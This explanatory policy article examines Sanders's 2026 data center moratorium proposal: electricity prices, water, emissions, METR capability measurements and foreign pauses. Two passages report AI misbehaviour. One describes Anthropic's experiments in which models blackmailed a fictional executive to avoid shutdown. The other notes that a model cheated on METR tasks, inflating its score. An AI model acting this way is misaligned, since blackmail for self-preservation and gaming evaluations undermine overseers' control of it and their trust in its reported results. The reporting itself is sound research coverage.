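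PJM announced the results of its 2027/28 auction on 17 December 2025, the day after Sanders's video, and attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 MW of growth in its forecast to data centers (PJM 2025). According to Utility Dive, the monitor later attributed $6.5 billion of the cost to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for centers not yet built. Such forecasts can be too low or too high. In the summer of 2025, new large loads were 14% above forecast in the Chicago area and 12% above in Dominion's territory in Virginia, but in three other zones they did not appear at all.

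A moratorium could therefore lower capacity prices well before it reduced anyone's electricity use, if PJM took the halted projects out of its forecast. It could not undo the auctions PJM has already held, which customers will be paying for until May 2029. PJM could also change the forecast without a halt. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone the next auction until it had changed the forecast. *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes PJM's own plan to remove large customers from the auction if they do not bring their own capacity.

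### How much of the increase is the data centers' fault

The monitor reruns each auction without data centers and compares the results. This shows how much data centers added to the price, given the power plants on offer. It does not explain why so few new plants were on offer, and Lahvis and colleagues found several reasons. Gas projects in PJM waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to connect and getting an agreement. Manufacturers of gas turbines have long backlogs. By some estimates, an efficient new gas plant now costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, up from less than half that for plants due to open in 2026 and 2027. In 2025, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of plants, which reduced the capacity it could count.

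If developers could build power plants as fast as data centers, the data centers would cost other customers much less. PJM has admitted problems with its processes but argues that demand grew so fast that prices would have risen anyway.

Capacity also accounts for only about a third of the increase in PJM's wholesale power costs. The full cost rose from $76.16 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*, and capacity made up $13.22 of that increase. Most of the rest came from higher energy prices. Data centers contributed to those too, but nobody has separated their share as carefully as they have for capacity.

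### Why data centers lower rates in some places

Much of what a household pays for electricity covers fixed costs such as wires, poles and existing power plants. A new customer can share those costs. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents of fixed costs per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $200 million to the utility's annual fixed costs, the figure stays at 10 cents. It falls to 9.2 cents if the data center adds only $100 million, and rises to 10.8 cents if it adds $300 million.

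The first case seems to have been more common in recent years. In a 2025 comparison of states, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that average electricity rates tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 where demand grew faster. That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that new demand always raises bills. But the comparison covers years when many grids had spare capacity, and it ends before PJM's prices jumped in June 2025.

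In Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the state legislature's audit commission reported in December 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under existing rates. But it estimated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040, because the utility would need so many new power plants and lines.

The effect also depends on how a state buys its power. New Jersey requires its utilities to buy electricity on the market, so its customers are "directly and fully exposed" to PJM's auctions, as Lahvis and colleagues put it. Average bills there rose by 17% to 20% in 2025. Where a utility owns its power plants and regulators set its rates according to its costs, a jump in the auction price has much less effect on bills. PJM notes that, for this reason, its $16.4 billion total overstates what customers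 pay. But customers of such a utility may have to pay for a power plant it builds for a data center that closes early or never opens.

These differences make national claims about bills unreliable. In their letter, the groups blame data centers for most of the 21.3% rise in rates from 2021 to 2024, but general consumer prices rose about 16% in that period, and natural gas prices spiked in 2022. In PJM, the capacity price fell from $140 to $28.92 over those years. The groups would have had a much better case if they had limited it to PJM since June 2025.

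Noor cites a Bloomberg figure of a 267% increase over five years in some areas near data centers. That figure refers to wholesale electricity prices at particular points on the grid. Household bills move much less because they also cover wires, taxes and other costs. Nationally, residential electricity prices rose by about 5% in 2025, according to Building Design+Construction's *Data center backlash building from both sides of the political spectrum*.

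### Water

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water. Food & Water Watch estimated that by 2028 AI data centers could use 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and 720 billion gallons of water "simply to cool the facilities". The electricity figure is plausible, since Smith and colleagues' central forecast implies more than 480 terawatt-hours for all data centers in 2030, but the water figure is implausible.

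Dividing one number by the other gives 2.4 gallons of water per kilowatt-hour, but evaporating about 0.4 gallons removes a kilowatt-hour of heat. Even if every AI data center removed all its heat by evaporation, 300 terawatt-hours would take around 120 billion gallons, plus some that operators flush out to prevent mineral buildup. Most centers evaporate far less than that. The group may have included water used by the power plants that supply the electricity, but that water does not cool the data centers. Food & Water Watch's petition for the Sanders bill, *Congress*, still uses the comparison with 18.5 million households.

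An earlier edition of the Berkeley study, from 2024, estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. American public water systems withdraw more than twice that amount every day. Power plants consumed about 211 billion gallons more to generate the centers' electricity. Most of the water used for data centers is therefore consumed at power plants, and the amount depends on whether the electricity comes from, say, a steam plant or a wind farm.

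Water is a serious problem mainly at the local level. In 2021, Google's data centers in the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water. In Virginia, the legislature's auditors found that most data centers used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more. Operators can cut their water use by circulating liquid in a closed loop and cooling it with air, but this usually takes more electricity, especially in hot weather. It might therefore suit a town short of water better than one with a strained grid.

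### Air pollution and emissions

Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and test them regularly. Camden Weber of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, told the Guardian that the boom was "choking neighborhoods with diesel fumes". The Virginia auditors were less concerned, because the generators seldom run and account for a small share of the region's pollution. Gas turbines that run around the clock are a bigger concern. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI began powering a data center with portable turbines before it had an air permit, and the county approved 15 of them in July 2025 over the objections of nearby residents.

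Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released, so the national total matters more. The letter's statement that data centers get 56% of their power from fossil fuels matches a 2024 study led by Gianluca Guidi of Harvard, which attributed about 2% of US greenhouse gas emissions to data centers. Fossil fuels generated around 60% of the country's electricity at the time, so 56% is close to what any large user would draw from the grid. But Guidi and colleagues found that data centers' electricity was 48% more carbon-intensive than average, because many are in regions that burn a lot of coal.

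Growth is the stronger argument. The Center for Biological Diversity estimated in October 2025 that data centers could come to account for nearly half of the power-sector emissions allowed under national climate targets, according to Noor. The estimate assumes that current trends continue, and the share is so high partly because the targets require total emissions to fall steeply. Emissions will depend heavily on what utilities burn to meet the new demand. Monitoring Analytics reports that in PJM, average demand rose by 3.7% in 2025 and solar output by 41.2%, but coal generation also rose by 19%. Data centers were only part of the reason for the increase in coal, because gas had become more expensive that year.

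Some remedies for high bills could make pollution worse. The market monitor wants data centers to bring their own new power plants so that other customers don't have to pay for them. Many of those plants would burn gas, which could pollute the air for people living next to the data centers.

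## The Stanford town hall of February 2026

Sanders had been calling for a moratorium for two months, but still had no bill, when he took the demand to Silicon Valley, home to several of the companies it would affect most. On 20 February 2026 he and Ro Khanna spoke at a town hall titled "Who Controls the Future of AI: The Oligarchs or The People?" Two student groups, the Stanford Speakers Bureau and the Stanford College Democrats, hosted it in the university's Memorial Auditorium. The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026) reported a full house of over 1,000. Khanna, writing for Fox News, counted more than 1,600 students and called it the largest turnout since Barack Obama visited in 2015. Both counts could be right, since the auditorium seats about 1,700.

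The event ended a trip of several days. On 18 February, in Los Angeles, Sanders had helped launch a campaign for a California ballot initiative to impose a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. According to Gambino, some very rich technology leaders had already left the state over the proposal or threatened to. Unlike the moratorium, which was meant to slow the industry, the tax would recover some of its wealth for the public.

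Earlier on the day of the town hall, Sanders and Khanna met privately with technology executives. Neither would name them. Khanna said only that they were "senior leaders" at the "most prominent tech companies", so it is impossible to tell how much the meetings influenced what Sanders said on stage.

### The argument on stage

Sanders started with the speed of change, comparing AI to the beginning of the Industrial Revolution but saying it was moving far faster. He called this the "most dangerous moment in the modern history of this country". He said Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale of what was coming and were unprepared for the "tsunami". Legislators usually write rules for a technology after learning from its early failures, and Sanders feared that AI would not leave them enough time to do so.

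He read out executives' predictions of widespread automation and repeated the forecast that AI and robots could eliminate tens of millions of jobs in a decade. Gambino cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and only 17% expected it to have a positive effect on the country.

Sanders also asked how the country would pay for Medicare and Social Security with fewer people working. Both programs depend heavily on payroll taxes. Employers and employees together pay 12.4% of wages toward Social Security, up to an annual limit, and 2.9% toward Medicare, so a job that pays $60,000 brings in $9,180 a year. If software replaces the worker and no new job makes up the lost wage, the programs lose that money, even if the employer's profits rise by more than the wage. The concern is sound if automation shrinks total wages.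 But a halt to construction would only postpone the problem, and Congress could deal with it by taxing something other than wages.

Sanders also worried that people would no longer feel needed. If machines do most of the work, he asked, "are we superfluous in the process?" In the Senate a few days later, he argued that doctors, janitors and snowplow operators all need to feel useful, and that people get to know one another through their jobs. A government check could replace lost wages, but not the feeling of being useful or the contact with other people. His staff's proposal for a 32-hour week fits this view, since people would work less but still be needed.

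Sanders then said that a restaurant in Washington had offered a Valentine's Day special for people and their "AI buddies". When the students laughed, he said that it might seem funny, but many people were coming to rely on AI for emotional support and nobody knew the long-term effects. He also warned that deepfakes, convincing fake photos and videos, threatened democracy. San José Spotlight reports that he recalled being a victim of one himself.

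Sanders said that AI and robotics were "neither good nor bad" and that the important question was who would benefit, a few billionaires or the general public. He repeated his December arguments about the billionaires' motives and the need for a moratorium to gain time.

The extra time from a moratorium would help only if Congress used it, but press accounts of the evening do not mention any laws that Sanders wanted Congress to pass during the halt. He did not set out conditions for ending it until the March bill. Khanna, who opposed a moratorium, did bring a list of principles.

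Students also asked about antitrust law, union membership and the cost of college. Sanders urged a student from West Virginia, where developers are planning many data centers, to go home and help build a political movement. Another audience member asked why American technology companies had done so much better than European ones. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, reported that Sanders mentioned the country's talented people and then went back to his usual speech. The magazine itself credited light regulation and comparatively low taxes. Economists would add other explanations, such as a single large market and plentiful venture capital. Sanders should have given a better answer, since he was proposing to halt a large part of the sector's investment.

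### How many young people turn to chatbots for support

Sanders again cited the Common Sense Media poll as evidence of emotional dependence. Its figure of 72% includes teenagers who had used AI for companionship only once. The poll surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025, and 52% used AI companions at least a few times a month. It counted dedicated apps such as Character.AI, and also general chatbots such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions. About a third of the teenagers had used AI for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes role-play and practicing conversations. Among users, 80% spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

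Pew asked a narrower question. *How Teens Use and View AI*, published four days after the town hall, reported that 12% of American teenagers, or more than 2 million, had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. The 12% is closer to what Sanders was describing than the 72% is, although someone who has asked a chatbot for advice is not necessarily dependent on it.

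It is hard to tell from surveys whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and socialized less with other people, but participants chose how much to chat, so the trial does not show whether heavy use was a cause or an effect.

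### From Stanford to the Senate floor

On 23 February, the day Denver announced its own moratorium, Sanders's office released a statement in which he said some very knowledgeable experts feared that AI could soon become smarter than humans and "escape human control". This fear was not one of the three points in his December video, and press accounts of the Stanford event do not mention it.

Two days later, Sanders gave the Senate a longer version of his case, with figures. According to the Congressional Record, he said researchers in California had told him that AI companies were building the plane as they flew it. He also said that Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, had told him there was a real chance that humans could lose control to AI. Sanders added that AI could already lie, cheat and "even blackmail".

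The blackmail remark probably refers to experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the models down. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair, but the researchers had designed the situation to leave them few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

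A moratorium meant to protect workers could end once Congress had passed a tax or a benefit program. One meant to keep people from losing control of AI could safely end only after someone had solved a technical problem, and nobody can say how long that will take. Sanders described his proposal inconsistently, promising legislation to "ban the development of new AI data centers" and calling it a moratorium a sentence later.

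### How METR measures the length of tasks

Sanders's main evidence for speed was that the length of tasks AI can complete "is doubling roughly every 7 months". The figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

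chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs, and k determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR reports h, the 50% time horizon, which is the value of t at which the AI has an even chance of success. If k were 1, an AI with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

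METR (2026) published new growth rates in January, a month before the speech. The table also includes the rate from METR's November update, as reported in the press, and converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

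Sanders's seven-month figure was therefore correct for the whole period, but it was the slowest rate METR had published. On the day of the town hall, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this prediction was much too low.

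METR's latest estimate is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however uncertainty in the human times was handled, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's harder tasks may also have gone to its stronger human testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could change the doubling time too, but this possible bias remains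 untested.

Long tasks cause most of the measurement problems. When METR revised its test in January, the test included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Results can also depend on what counts as success. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

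Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range between early 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore reflect the choice of tasks, but that would not explain the continued growth since then.

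METR's tasks are unlike most work, which is a bigger limitation for Sanders's argument about jobs. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its human testers have about as much knowledge of a project as a new hire, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no computer can grade.

For the November update, METR added some tasks that require more judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

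Naam (2026), an author and investor, tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. He estimated the length of real task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The two kinds of task differ in so many ways that the exact ratios don't mean much, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Sanders was right that AI is progressing quickly on tasks like METR's, and the progress is even faster than he said. He left out that the measure covers mostly technical work and is based on a 50% success rate.

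### $670 billion and the Moon landing

Sanders told the Senate that four AI companies would spend "some $670 billion" in 2026 to build data centers. The number probably came from a Wall Street Journal report that month on Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, excerpted by Low (2026). In February Fortune (2026) quoted a similar estimate from the investment firm Apollo Global Management of $646 billion, or about 2% of US gross domestic product. By the end of April the four companies had raised their spending plans, and another article in Fortune (2026) reported that the total could pass $700 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

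Sanders's figure was therefore sound and, if anything, soon became too low. But it covers all of the companies' capital spending, including data centers in other countries and Amazon's warehouses, so the amount going into American data centers is smaller.

He also said that, as a share of GDP, the spending was ten times what the country spent each year on the Moon landing. This holds for an average year. The Apollo program cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or roughly 0.2% of GDP over those years, while the companies' planned $670 billion is about 2.1% of GDP in 2026. The ratio is smaller for the busiest years. NASA's whole budget peaked in 1966 at about 0.7% of GDP, a third of the companies' share. TechRadar puts Apollo's total cost at $250–300 billion in today's money, less than half of what the four companies planned to spend in a single year.

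At Stanford and again in the Senate, Sanders called AI spending "the most significant investment in human history", which is an overstatement. According to the Journal, the 2026 spending was larger relative to the economy than the railroad expansion of the 1850s or the interstate highways, but smaller than the Louisiana Purchase of 1803. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts American railroad spending at 6.0% of GDP at its peak in 1870 and spending on the Second World War at 37.8%. Tunguz is an investor writing on a blog, and such old figures are rough, but AI spending would have to triple to match even the railroad estimate. The AI boom, led by a handful of companies, may well be the largest private investment boom in dollars.

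### "100 times the impact"

Sanders quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders said this meant it would have "100 times the impact".

The quotation is nearly right, although Hassabis was more cautious in August 2025, when he said "maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ‘10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*). The multiplication is wrong. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Hassabis says he means a change "over a decade instead of a century". If the Industrial Revolution brought one unit of change over 100 years, AI would bring ten units over ten years. The yearly change would be 100 times as great (1 unit instead of 0.01), but the total would be only ten times as great.

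A hundredfold increase in the pace would have strengthened Sanders's argument that Congress could not keep up. But the comparison is a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever the human mind can, which Hassabis thinks still needs several major advances. He repeated the comparison at Stanford in June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Nobody can check it yet, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the impact of an industrial revolution.

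Some other figures in the speech were loose. Sanders said Jeff Bezos planned to replace at least 600,000 Amazon workers with robots. The New York Times had reported in October 2025 that Amazon's managers hoped automation would let them avoid hiring more than 600,000 additional people by 2033, which means fewer future jobs but not 600,000 dismissals. Sanders also described Meta's Louisiana data center as "the size of Manhattan", but the site Meta announced was 2,250 acres, about a sixth of Manhattan's land area. The estimate that it would use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes is reasonable for a project that Meta expects to reach 2 GW by 2030.

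### Had Congress done anything about AI?

Sanders was wrong if he meant that Congress had ignored AI. The Senate's leaders held nine closed forums on AI in 2023 and published a policy roadmap in 2024. A bipartisan House task force issued a report with 89 recommendations that December. Congress had also passed laws to coordinate and fund AI research, train federal staff and subsidize American chip factories. Most of these laws were meant to help the country develop AI faster or use it better.

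Congress had done much less about the harms Sanders described. The table shows where it stood on four of them on 20 February 2026.

| Concern | Enacted | Proposed but not enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Nothing specific to AI | Quarterly reports on layoffs caused by AI |
| Chatbot companions | Nothing specific to AI | Ban on AI companions for minors |
| Deepfakes | Take It Down Act (2025), on sexual images | Right for victims of sexual deepfakes to sue, passed by the Senate in January 2026 |
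| Loss of control | Pentagon committee to study advanced AI | Mandatory testing before release |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, which shows that Congress could act when the harm was clear and the remedy narrow. But the act does not address the political deepfakes that worried Sanders, on which more than two dozen states had passed their own laws.

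No federal law required companies to test powerful models before releasing them. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden had required developers to report their largest training runs and share safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation shows how easily rules can be undone without a law behind them, which supports Sanders's view that Congress needed to act.

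The only AI moratorium that either chamber of Congress had passed was on state regulation. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1, but Congress had not agreed on AI rules of its own.

"Unprepared" was therefore a fair description of the law, although "not a clue" was unfair to members of Congress who had spent years studying AI. Sanders went further in the Senate when he discussed how people would live if AI took their jobs, saying he was not aware that anyone in Congress was "even talking about this issue in a serious way". Three months earlier, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Sanders's own staff had recommended much the same thing in October.

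## Khanna's alternative, and earlier pauses abroad

Khanna agreed with most of what Sanders said at Stanford. In the version of his remarks published by Fox News (2026), he wrote that technology billionaires were taking control of the economy, the media and politics, and that their priority for AI was to eliminate jobs and extract profits. But he also expected AI to help cure cancer, cut housing costs and make it easier to start a business. He called himself an "AI democratist" and said he wanted "not to slow innovation, but to ensure its benefits reach every American".

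Someone who expects those benefits has a reason to oppose a halt, because it would delay the benefits as well as the layoffs. Khanna said in May "We are going to need data centers", although in the same interview he called them "extractive, predatory tools" as companies currently run them (Angelo, 2026, *Ro Khanna blames 'clueless' boomers for Gen Z booing AI*). He told Broadband Breakfast that he did not support the moratorium and wanted a "new social contract", under which data centers would use renewable energy and dry cooling, pay for their electricity and invest in the places around them. He also represents many of the companies a moratorium would hurt. That probably makes it harder for him to support one, though he has backed a wealth tax that many of their owners dislike.

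### The seven principles

Khanna presented seven principles for a democratic AI. Most of them would need new federal laws.

1. Keep humans in the loop. Khanna would begin with the country's 3.5 million truck drivers and keep a person in the cab of every self-driving truck, just as airliners keep pilots. Congress would have to require this nationally, because some states already allow trucks with nobody aboard. Trucking companies would then pay for both the software and the driver, which removes much of the reason to automate.
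2. Make every large company bargain with its workers, through unions or elected representatives, over new roles for displaced workers and a share of the gains from AI. Employers now have to bargain only where most of the workers have chosen a union, and only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. Congress would have to rewrite much of American labor law.
3. Fix the tax code's "anti-human bias". Khanna cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that companies pay about zero tax on digital tools, while employers and employees together pay around 30% on wages. Congress could close the gap by taxing equipment more or wages less, but taxes on wages fund Social Security and Medicare. Khanna also wants a yearly "data dividend", a check to every American for the data they generate, and someone would have to decide what those data are worth.
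4. Create a Future Workforce Administration to employ people in public service, and open 1,000 trade schools and technology institutes. The money would come from a "modest" wealth tax and a "token tax" on AI that displaces labor. He probably means a charge on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. The tax authorities would have to distinguish AI that displaces workers from AI that helps them, which is much like the problem of defining a robot for a robot tax.
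5. Make data centers serve the communities that power them. Besides meeting the terms of his social contract, companies would provide computing for schools and libraries, create local technology jobs and fund startups. States and towns would have to enforce much of this, since they set most retail electricity rates and approve most sites.
6. Stop AI from "weaponizing our public discourse". Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Khanna would end that protection for violent content that a platform amplifies, and would make platforms let people connect across them. Courts would have to decide what counts as amplification, and platforms would probably argue that the law violated their free speech.
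7. Regulate advanced AI through a strong federal agency, as the government regulates nuclear energy and aviation, and require independent testing of the most advanced models. Khanna thought the existing federal center for AI standards was too weak because it relied on voluntary cooperation. A new agency would need tests reliable enough to justify blocking a model.

Sanders could accept nearly all of this, and his staff's October report had proposed versions of several items. But Khanna would let construction continue while Congress writes the laws, and Sanders would stop it. If Congress did nothing, Khanna's approach would let companies keep building without the protections he wants, while Sanders's would prevent new AI data centers from being built until Congress acted. A halt would put pressure on the industry to accept new laws, and Khanna did not explain what would create that pressure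 without one.

### Khanna's move toward a pause

In April, Khanna was still arguing for "well-crafted regulation" at an event with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Stanford University's *Political and industry leaders explore AI's future* (2026). He changed his position on data centers that summer after touring 15 counties in Pennsylvania, where he grew up. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights'* (2026) reports that people raised data centers more than any other issue. "I was surprised by the anger about it in Pennsylvania," Khanna said, and concluded that "we've got to pause it in states like Pennsylvania". Later in August he told Axios that he supported a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. He also had a political reason to change his position, since all three are swing states and he may run for president in 2028.

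Khanna has not endorsed a national halt. Asked at a public event in August whether he supported state moratoriums like New York's, he called it a "state-by-state, community-by-community decision" (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026). In October, *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) still described Khanna's plan and the Moratorium Act as competing visions.

That plan is a House resolution, the Data Center Bill of Rights, which Rep. Ro Khanna announced on 6 August. Under the rights listed in his office's *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026), communities could reject any data center through a transparent process, and states could not overrule them. Communities could also demand that a data center not raise anyone's electricity rates, and would receive an independent report on its effects before deciding. States could pause new data centers until they had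 passed "real protections" on bills, water and local control. Sanders would similarly halt construction until new laws pass, but Khanna would leave that decision to each state.

The resolution would also let communities ban data centers within 2,500 feet of homes, schools and hospitals. Khanna took the distance from a 2020 grand jury report on gas wells in Pennsylvania and conceded to The Philadelphia Inquirer that the hazards were different. That radius covers about 450 acres, so a single house could rule out a large site. A suburb that imposed this limit would effectively ban data centers.

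The resolution is nonbinding, as Common Dreams' *Khanna Introduces 'Data Center Bill of Rights'* notes, so Congress would still have to pass a law to give anyone these rights.

### How Singapore paused and reopened

In his fifth principle, Khanna recommended looking at "what Singapore has done with their data centers for a balanced solution". Singapore now has strict rules on efficiency and clean energy, but it first stopped new data centers for about three years.

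Singapore's government acted because the industry was growing fast in a small country. It had approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of computing capacity on state industrial land in five years, up from 307 MW in the previous five, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a member of parliament. By 2020, data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*.

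In 2019 the government told the industry that it would pause both the release of state land for data centers and their development on state land already in use. It could do this without a new law because it owned the land. Existing data centers kept running during the pause, while officials consulted companies about how to grow using less energy and water.

In January 2022 the trade ministry announced that the review was complete and that Singapore would be "more selective" about which data centers it accepted (*Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022)). The ministry counted more than 70 at the time, with about 1,000 MW of capacity. Later that year the government invited companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity, and in 2023 it awarded 80 MW (Caillavet, *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres* (2025)). Caillavet says the moratorium lasted four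 years, while the Ministry of Communications and Information says three (*MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024)), presumably because they date the end differently.

A second competition opened in December 2025 with stricter rules, set out in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). One required a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or lower. PUE is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so cooling and everything else may add at most 25% to what the computers draw. This limit is near the efficient end of Epoch AI's range for large AI sites, and Singapore's heat makes it harder to meet. But it applies at full computing load, and a partly used center may have a higher PUE.

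At least half of each center's power also had to come from approved green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on buildings. Companies had to show how they would contribute to the economy, for instance through research and training.

Singapore received more than 20 proposals. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia. All four will build on Jurong Island, where the government is developing a low-carbon data center park. The government will consider another round in 18 to 24 months. These centers have not opened yet, so it is not yet known whether they can buy enough green fuel at an affordable price.

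The two competitions awarded 280 MW in the seven years after the pause began, or about 40 MW a year. Before the pause, Singapore approved around 150 MW a year. The comparison is rough because Singapore also has a separate scheme for projects of special strategic value and companies can upgrade old sites, but the slowdown clearly outlasted the pause. The four winners together received a fifth as much power as one 1 GW American campus.

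According to pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026), Singapore's pause redirected large operators to Malaysia, and the state of Johor, just across the strait, became Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data center hub. Singapore had kept its own energy demand down partly by shifting it to Malaysia, though some operators would have gone there anyway for the cheap land and electricity. By February 2026, Malaysia was restricting non-AI data centers because of its own energy concerns.

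### What the Singapore model means for the argument

Khanna opposed a national moratorium, but the Singaporean system he recommended grew out of one. Supporters of a halt can reasonably cite Singapore, which stopped, wrote better rules and started again without losing the industry's interest. When Axios asked Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, about a pause, he replied, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Singapore had an answer because the officials who imposed the pause also wrote the rules that replaced it, whereas in the United States Congress would have to agree on new rules.

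Khanna could reply that he was recommending the rules, which a government can adopt without stopping construction first. But Singapore's rules work partly because capacity is scarce. When 20 companies compete for four places, they have a strong reason to promise more than the minimum. The federal government does not ration data center capacity, and Khanna has not proposed that it should. American states that copied only the efficiency standard would be adopting the easier part of the system.

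### Amsterdam and Dublin

European cities paused data centers at about the same time, also because they were short of power and land. The Dutch municipalities of Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer acted first, and the Dutch government later imposed a separate halt on the largest sites. In Dublin, the national grid operator, EirGrid, stopped accepting new data center connections after the energy regulator tightened its rules, but construction was never formally banned.

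| Pause | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, from July 2019 | New data centers without existing permission | About a year | Designated districts; in Amsterdam, a limit of about 670 MW of growth by 2030 and a PUE of 1.2 |
| Netherlands, from February 2022 | Sites over 10 hectares and 70 MW, outside two northern areas | Nine months planned | A lasting rule confining such sites to those two areas |
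| Dublin, from about the end of 2021 | New grid connections | About four years | Power plants or storage to match demand, and new renewable projects for 80% of annual use |

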